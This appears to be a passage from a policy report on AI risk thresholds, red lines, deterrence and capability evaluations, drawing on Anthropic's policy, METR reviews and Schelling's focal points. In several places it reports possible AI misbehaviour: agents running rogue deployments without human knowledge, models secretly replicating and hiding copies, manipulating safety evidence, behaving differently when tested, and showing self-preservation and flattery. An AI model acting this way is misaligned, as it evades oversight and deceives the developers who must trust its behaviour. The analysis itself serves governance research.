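Anthropic has also taken precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such an analysis only above the threshold. Acting early is sensible when a threshold is vague and the safeguard takes little effort, as a report does. A company would find it much harder to pause development every time it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

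METR (2026) found that the risk report Anthropic published the same month did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and imprecise questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

### Had progress doubled?

By August 2026, whether a threshold had been crossed depended on small differences in measurement. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but judged it less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

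METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also said those models might already have crossed the threshold, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On the same day, November 5, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving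 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give the figures behind this conclusion.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, perhaps as little as 1.3 or as much as 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
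| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

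The estimates are good evidence that progress sped up, but not of whether it sped up by more or less than a factor of 2. Anthropic's threshold was a definite number, and the uncertainty was about where the company stood relative to it. That number is also little help in locating the danger threshold, since nobody knows whether the danger begins when the pace of progress doubles, sooner or much later.

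Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. The same problem would arise in any agreement between rivals, because data showing how fast a company is progressing may also help its competitors catch up.

Readers of the same material drew different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,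 not on what it had observed from current models.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Anthropic's policy allows this, since the threshold applies when the company can "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months of waiting for proof allows as much progress as a year did before.

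An expectation is also harder for others to verify. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts and other material from METR's study. A rival that wanted to respond to the declaration would have to take Anthropic's word for it.

### What followed from meeting it

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers and to have AI search records of all critical development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for misalignment, and to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had started some of this work before November. Anthropic postponed a training run at the end of that month, but the policy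 does not require it to stop development at this threshold, and the measures it had listed did not include a pause.

The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. At this threshold, a developer should be able to show that even a state-backed group could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around the rules on their use. It should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their safety. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

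Anthropic has a firmer obligation when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information needed to judge the risk. At least one independent reviewer must then see the full report and publish an assessment. Depending on how Anthropic interprets its declaration, the declaration alone may not trigger this obligation, because the company declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress and denies that its newest released model has met it. As of November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

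### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy also contains promises that apply only if its competitors are in a certain position. In the table, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
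| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". None of the three promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but the decision would be its own.

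If two companies adopt the second promise and neither can yet show that its risks are contained, neither has to delay, because neither has evidence that the other is safe. If both can show this, each must keep up its standards as long as the other does. The promise therefore works like a strategy in a stag hunt that can sustain cooperation between companies that are already careful but cannot start it. Hidden capabilities also make the first promise hard to trigger, because a leader can rarely be sure that nobody is close behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

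Anthropic justifies its conditional promises by the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The original policy had promised safeguards regardless of what competitors did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that its commitments were firmer.

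Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully argue that withdrawing would only reduce the total from about 3 percent to 2, but if all three continue for that reason, the total stays at about 3 percent. Anthropic's policy contains some protection against this. If such an argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

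### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54 percent.

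| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Even the combined best practices are weakest on analysing risks and setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most also kept discretion over major decisions, using phrases like "may consider" in passages about pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its promises. Thresholds this vague make poor focal points, since rivals cannot expect each other to stop at them.

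The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. They also involve subjective judgment, and the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop it. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

Companies have practical reasons for keeping their rules flexible. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests every three months, but the company found that this schedule left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because these could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The updated policy instead required the company to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

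The same update removed a fixed safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, between a tested model and a threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation could not yet show how large the margin should be. A developer that doesn't know how close it is to a threshold needs a margin more than one that does, though the criticism of the sixfold figure is fair. Groups in the climate games faced a similar choice, and most aimed for the middle of the range where the threshold might lie, although safety required aiming for the top.

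### No plan for responding together

Even a well-defined threshold applies only to a company's own models. Mengesha argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups would be discussing their options for the first time or acting without knowing what the others would decide. No company has much reason to fix this alone, because preparedness is a public good.

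Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan that specified what would make them act, what they would do and how much they would spend. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

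Mengesha bases part of this argument on the climate experiments and attributes their result to players' uncertainty about how others would respond. That uncertainty explains only part of the result. Above the dividing line in the Barrett–Dannenberg model, a player does better by withholding even when everyone else is sure to contribute in full. Publishing plans could help companies that are in a coordination game, but it would not remove this incentive to withhold.

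The bonds could help sustain cooperation, because they change what a company gains by breaking its word. When the threshold in the chip game lay between 140 and 160, a player gained €0.20 for each costly chip withheld, so a bond that cost the player more than that per chip would have made full cooperation an equilibrium again. With a range of 100 to 200, the penalty would have had to exceed €0.80 per chip. For AI companies, someone would also have to set the size of the bond without knowing how much a company gains by continuing, and establish that the condition for forfeiting it had been met.

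## International red lines as focal points

A threshold that one company sets for itself doesn't bind its rivals, so campaigners and some governments want red lines that apply to everyone. Like any agreed limit, a red line can fail because it is set beyond the danger threshold. Its main potential benefit is that rivals who barely trust each other would know where the others intend to stop. During the Cold War, when the rivals were nuclear powers, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how such expectations form.

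### Why limits in war are differences of kind

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reports informal experiments in which people tried to match a partner's choice without communicating. Asked to pick heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and six chose tails. Asked where and when to meet in New York City, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The respondents were in New Haven, which may explain the choice of station, since what seems obvious depends on who is choosing.

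An option also works better as a focal point if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

People converge on the obvious option even when it is bad for one of them. If two parachutists must find each other and the only landmark is far from one of them, that one has to do most of the walking. A focal point can therefore be unfair, or leave both sides worse off than a limit they could have negotiated.

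Schelling used this idea to explain limits in war. In the Second World War, the European armies did not use poison gas against each other. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, but a rule of "no gas" was clear without explanation. In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons, and Schelling thought a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to sustain.

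By the end of the 1950s, some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw them as just another form of artillery. Schelling concluded instead that because nuclear weapons now came in every size, no particular size stood out as a place to stop, so the obvious limit was to use none. Someone who makes concessions along a continuous scale also has trouble convincing an opponent that they will go no further. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions.

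The taboo on using nuclear weapons grew stronger with age. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to remove the taboo in 1953, and that President Eisenhower said two years later that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. By 1964, President Johnson was citing 19 years without nuclear attacks as a reason why using the weapons would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling warns that an opponent of such a limit may try to break it where little is at stake, to make it easier to ignore later.

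### Four tests for a red line

Schelling expected people to converge on limits that were simple, discrete, qualitative and obvious. A red line for AI should therefore be discrete, so that a developer cannot cross it through a series of small steps, each easy to excuse. Rivals should be able to see when someone crosses it, because otherwise they cannot respond. They should also interpret it the same way, or they will disagree about whether someone has crossed it.

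AI adds a fourth test, which is that the line must be far enough short of the danger threshold for rivals to notice a violation and stop it in time. If that takes six months, the line must be at least six months of progress short of the threshold. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, the same margin lasts only three months. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so nobody can check that a line passes. Moving the line back makes it more likely to pass but gives up more of AI's benefits.

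The tests for a good red line can conflict. An obvious stopping place may be so far short of the danger that few developers would accept it, or it may be beyond the danger. A line at the right distance may be an arbitrary point on a continuous scale, with nothing to make it stand out.

### The main proposals

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly increase their own power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. They also should not be able to mislead their developers or regulators about whether they could do these things.

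The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them, but it didn't specify the lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed the call, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

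Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's organisers, found that almost every member of the UN Security Council supported regulation or red lines when it discussed AI that month. The United States rejected centralised global governance, although President Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. In November 2026, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi remained divided. Governments had not reached the agreement by early December.

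The Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law, tried to make the lines more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in 2026, describes a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. They discussed 18 red lines in seven areas, from nuclear launch to children's safety. The red lines had notable support but did not represent a consensus. Participants mostly thought governments should work through existing laws and coalitions instead of waiting for a global treaty.

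The United States and China have come closest to a shared line on military uses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways, first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

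Those are different lines. A ban on autonomous major actions leaves room to argue about what counts as major, much as a limit on gas would have. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's account of an earlier summit in September used the even broader phrase "always under human control" (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). The two countries also agreed at that summit to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

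### Applying the tests to four candidates

| Proposed line | Discrete? | Visible to rivals? | Understood alike? | Short of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI copies itself without approval | The act is, the ability isn't | Only if somebody finds the copy | Mostly | Perhaps, if early attempts are easy to stop |
| No AI helps build weapons of mass destruction | No, help comes in degrees | Only through expert tests | The weapons are, the help isn't | Uncertain, and some models may already be past it |
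| No automated AI research | Only as a total ban | No | No | Unknown |
| No AI launches nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Mostly, except for what counts as human control | Yes, but only for this danger |

**Autonomous replication** is easier to define than most behaviours because a program either has or hasn't started an unapproved copy of itself on another computer. The post on the OECD's site contrasts it with power-seeking, which is hard to distinguish from a model seeking the computing power it needs for its task. But the ability to replicate against real security improves gradually. In 2025, Segerie thought that models could replicate in principle but not yet at full scale across the internet, which may no longer be true of newer models. A ban on replication would also be triggered only once a model had tried it, and a capable model might hide the copy.

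A red line against **help with weapons of mass destruction** could build on existing treaties. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons already ban whole classes of weapon, and some participants in the Athens Roundtable wanted courts to apply them to AI. This would settle which weapons the line covers but not how much help is too much. A model that explains school chemistry helps a little, but far less than one that corrects a failed experiment. Measuring the difference takes experts, who may not want to publish tests that could also serve as instructions.

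**Automated AI research** makes the weakest focal point. Participants in London noted that AI already helps to build AI, so any limit short of a total ban would be arbitrary. A total ban would be a clear line, but the leading companies crossed it long ago. Anthropic has reworded its own threshold for automated research several times, and most of the best evidence about whether the company has crossed that threshold is confidential. The participants also discussed banning models that update their own weights while in use. That line is clearer, but it would not cover a model that writes the code for its successor.

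Segerie offers OpenAI's threshold as an example of a more precise line. AI could cross it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. A developer that took three months to confirm this pace would have built about three more generations by then. OpenAI's definition avoids some of this delay by also counting a superhuman AI researcher as a crossing, but somebody would have to decide when a model was superhuman.

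A ban on AI control of nuclear launch is the clearest example of such a red line, and the nuclear taboo supports it. It is also easy to accept because few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine. But rivals cannot see inside each other's command systems. The Athens Roundtable report warns that a human might merely rubber-stamp what a machine recommends, and the faster the machine works, the less time anyone has to disagree. The ban could prevent one terrible accident, but it would not slow the development of more capable AI.

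### Are the proposed lines clear enough?

One critic of the Global Call objected that almost none of its examples were particularly red or clear. AI already assists mass surveillance and impersonates people, and a model may already have crossed the line on weapons of mass destruction. No obvious point separates models that can replicate themselves from those that cannot. The critic invented bad red lines in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs, to show how little the label excludes. The critic also worried that signatories had agreed to very different things without realising it.

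Segerie replied that the exact wording has to come from negotiation. The organisers were too unsure of the details to put specific lines in the call, and Segerie thought some of the wordings they considered would have done net harm. A specific line would also probably have made the campaign fail. The lack of specific lines explains how the call attracted so many signatures, but it also means that the signatories support having red lines without having agreed where they should be, so they don't yet have a focal point in Schelling's sense.

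Segerie also argued that the lack of a natural threshold is a reason to create one. AI may become superintelligent gradually, so waiting for an obvious stopping point could mean never stopping. The limits that nuclear and aviation regulators set on the chance of an accident could have been ten times higher or lower, but Segerie considers having a limit more important than its exact value.

Schelling's work partly supports this. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he grants that, with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Rivals need landmarks only when they can't negotiate properly. The post on the OECD's site suggests that negotiators could first agree on what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then work through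 individual cases until little doubt remained in between.

An arbitrary number works in aviation because a regulator can measure the risk reasonably well and ground the aircraft. For frontier AI, no regulator can measure the risk that well or enforce a halt across national borders. An arbitrary limit is also easier to move, because anyone who wants to go slightly further can ask why it was set at that point. Segerie recognises the need for enforcement and suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect AI companies.

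The post on the OECD's site calls for developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, but says that developers of today's language models probably cannot do so. Insisting on such proof would make many existing models illegal. Governments could accept weaker evidence, but they would then have to argue again over a matter of degree, namely how strong the evidence must be.

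### What a focal point can change

Even a perfectly clear line helps only if the parties would rather respect it when they expect the others to. The two-country games from the start make the difference easy to calculate. Let p be the chance, in one country's view, that its rival will hold back. In the coordination game, where the catastrophe costs each country 4, the expected payoffs are

holding back: 6p

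accelerating: 2 + 2p

Holding back is better for a country once it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If a red line raises each country's confidence that the other will hold back from 40 percent to 60 percent, it can turn a race into mutual restraint without changing any payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the catastrophe costs each country 1, the payoffs are

holding back: 3 + 3p

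accelerating: 5 + 2p

Accelerating is now better for every possible value of p. Even a country certain that its rival will respect the line gets 7 by crossing it and only 6 by stopping. A focal point can help parties choose between equilibria, but this game has only one. The Magdeburg students faced the same difficulty when the threshold was uncertain, and their groups fell far short of the targets they had proposed.

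A focal point can still help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because it settles what counts as a violation. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* describes the limit on gas as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use", and both sides knew exactly what would bring gas in return. The 1925 treaty against chemical weapons gave them a rule to follow, but Schelling did not think the treaty explained why they followed it.

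The equivalent response among AI developers would be to resume racing, which deters cheating only if the others discover it in time to catch up.

### Trade restrictions and access to chips

If a red line alone does not give countries enough reason to respect it, they can add a penalty for crossing it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that holds back can reduce an accelerating rival's payoff by 2 without reducing its own. Accelerating alone is then worth 5 instead of 7, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Both countries may still race, since neither can credibly punish the other for something it is doing too. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a clear red line can help countries settle on restraint.

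The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to work this way. Members may not trade in ozone-destroying chemicals, or in certain products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. In an example with 20 countries, each would pay 6 to comply and gains 1 from trade with each of the others. If members and outsiders don't trade with each other, joining is worthwhile once 13 of the other 19 have joined. Joining then costs a country 12, made up of 6 in lost trade and 6 to comply, while staying out would cost it 13 in lost trade. With only 12 other members, joining would cost 13 and staying out would cost 12.

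Either all countries join or none do, so each needs some assurance that enough others will take part. The Montreal Protocol provided this by taking effect only after countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled had ratified it. Every country eventually joined, partly because the treaty restricted trade with non-members, but also because companies developed substitutes and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

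The ozone treaty also drew a line that customs officers could check, because a shipment either contains a banned chemical or does not. They could do this without anyone knowing exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take. AI has no such substance, and the nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, a physical object that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose a compute cap under which only members of the agreement could own large clusters of these chips.

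Chip restrictions already exist, but they do not reward restraint. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts that in December 2025 Trump announced licences for the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Nearly a year later, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China. If China expects the same restrictions whatever its developers do, it has no reason to restrain them.

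Denying China chips may also be becoming a weaker penalty. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Access to foreign chips is most valuable as a reward while a country still needs them. Denying chips to China also does not restrain American developers, so an agreement between the two countries would need a penalty that applied to both.

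### Sabotage as a penalty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a penalty that either power could impose, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to seize control through superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Fear of this response would deter each state from trying. The paper argues that the major powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

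A state could create the sharp threshold that AI may lack by reliably sabotaging any project that went beyond a certain point. This would be a less destructive version of the catastrophe machine that Barrett joked about, and the state's rivals would not need to agree about whether AI itself was dangerous.

Critics mainly worry about where that point lies. David Abecassis, who worked on the draft treaty with Scher, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence needs red lines that both sides understand and that leave enough time to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry especially about AI that conducts AI research without people, the candidate that did worst on the tests above.

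Uncertainty about which step will trigger a penalty weakens deterrence, just as uncertainty about the danger threshold does. Suppose a developer gains 5 from each step forward and would lose 50 if a rival sabotaged its project. The developer stops if it knows that the next step will trigger an attack. But if the trigger is equally likely to be any of the next 20 steps, the expected loss from the next step is only 2.5, so the developer continues. The threat deters the developer only if the range is narrower than 10 steps.

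States can narrow that range by announcing their lines, but they cannot narrow the uncertainty about the danger threshold itself this way. An announced line shows a rival how far it can safely go, so a state may prefer to be vague. It may also hesitate to carry out its threat, since an attack on a data centre could start a war. If a developer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that its rival would attack, crossing even a known line adds an expected loss of just 5, which is no more than the developer gains from the step.

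## Shared capability evaluations and what they can narrow down

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, but even a precise one doesn't show how capable a model must be before catastrophe becomes likely. If American and Chinese testers both found that a model could do a day's programming unaided, they could still disagree about whether the danger begins with models that can do a day's work or only with those that can do a year's.

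### From an ability to a danger

To judge whether an ability is dangerous, evaluators need a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the ability could lead to harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains one for "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents used inside AI companies had the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

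Rivals learn more from this than from a test score, because it connects what agents can do with what could stop them. But the conclusion depends on METR's judgment about which steps matter, and METR did not estimate how likely a rogue deployment was to become a catastrophe.

Human-uplift trials directly test one link in a threat model. Researchers give some volunteers access to an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. The volunteers cannot make a real weapon, so they work on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it, the success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 24 points higher. Even a precise result would not show how many people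 want to carry out an attack.

Incident data could show how often AI abilities lead to real harm, but there is little of it, and much less than in aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of an expert meeting, recounts that the US aviation regulator limits the chance of certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set similar limits for AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have a short record of incidents. Three years without a catastrophe, for example, would be weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of one were 20 percent each year, the world would have about an even chance of getting through all three.

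### One evaluation from tasks to decision

METR's measurement of time horizons is an example of a capability evaluation. It uses software tasks, which matter for the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR first times human experts on each task or, for many of the longest tasks, estimates how long they would take. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people need.

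In a simplified version of this curve, a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a task that takes people t hours with probability

h / (h + t).

A model with a 12-hour horizon then succeeds at 80 percent of 3-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI.

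In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is wide partly because the model had solved nearly all the tasks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons kept growing at that pace, the interval would span about seven months of progress.

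Suppose that rival developers had agreed to stop at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. Anthropic could have continued based on the best estimate of 12 hours. But the interval includes 40, so a rule that required 95 percent confidence of being below the limit would have stopped it. The developers would therefore have to agree in advance on how to treat uncertainty as well as on the limit, or each could choose the interpretation that suited it.

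Anthropic had the harder task of deciding whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level research. That research involves months of work and choices that software tests don't cover, and Anthropic relied partly on subjective judgments when it concluded that the model couldn't.

### Why test results can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't bring out its full ability, a problem known as incomplete elicitation. The model may need better instructions, more time, suitable tools or several attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Two teams testing the same model could therefore honestly report 10 percent and 65 percent. The 65 percent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 10 percent figure to one who will get caught after a single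 failure.

Results also depend on how closely the test resembles real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time inside AI companies. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index into METR's horizons. But the gap suggests that tidy tasks with clear instructions can make models look much more capable than they are in ordinary work. Incomplete elicitation makes models look less capable than they are, but the two errors may not cancel out.

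Once models solve nearly all of a test, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In early December 2026, the news page *AI Safety* reported that OpenAI models had solved what was described as the hardest British cybersecurity test. Newsroom America reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. These tasks leave more room for improvement but are slower to check, and some need human judges, who may disagree. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

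Some models also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, so good results may not show how they behave at other times.

### Joint tests by governments

Two countries that test the same model differently may disagree about it even without a political reason to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tries to reduce such differences. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

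The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name reflects a narrower aim of improving the science of testing.

The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects tested.

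These exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, not to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member of the network except the United States. China is not a member, so neither of the two leading AI powers is on those lists.

The most useful figure rivals could get from a joint test would be how much teams' results differ when they test the same model independently. Suppose one team measures a success rate of 30 percent on a dangerous task and another measures 50 percent. If the rivals had agreed on a limit of 40 percent, they could still dispute whether the model exceeded it, because each side could cite the result it preferred. If the teams' results were usually within two points of each other, they would agree on whether most models exceeded the limit.

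In July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which should help to narrow such differences. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the guidance covers how to choose tests, bring out a model's full ability, and keep settings and scoring comparable. The network plans further work on agents. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Rivals could do the same before testing a model, so that neither could decide what a result meant after seeing it.

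The institutes also need access to models. Britain's is one of the most experienced, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. A company could stop cooperating just when a test mattered most. More governments are creating institutes. Germany decided to do so in June 2026, though Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that it has yet to settle what happens if the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

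### Companies testing each other's models

Rival companies can test each other without waiting for governments. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of each other's public models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse AI, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the tests found flaws in both companies' models.

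The exercise showed that competitors can examine each other's products and publish unwelcome results. But it mostly examined how models behave, not the most dangerous things they can do, and it covered only models already on sale.

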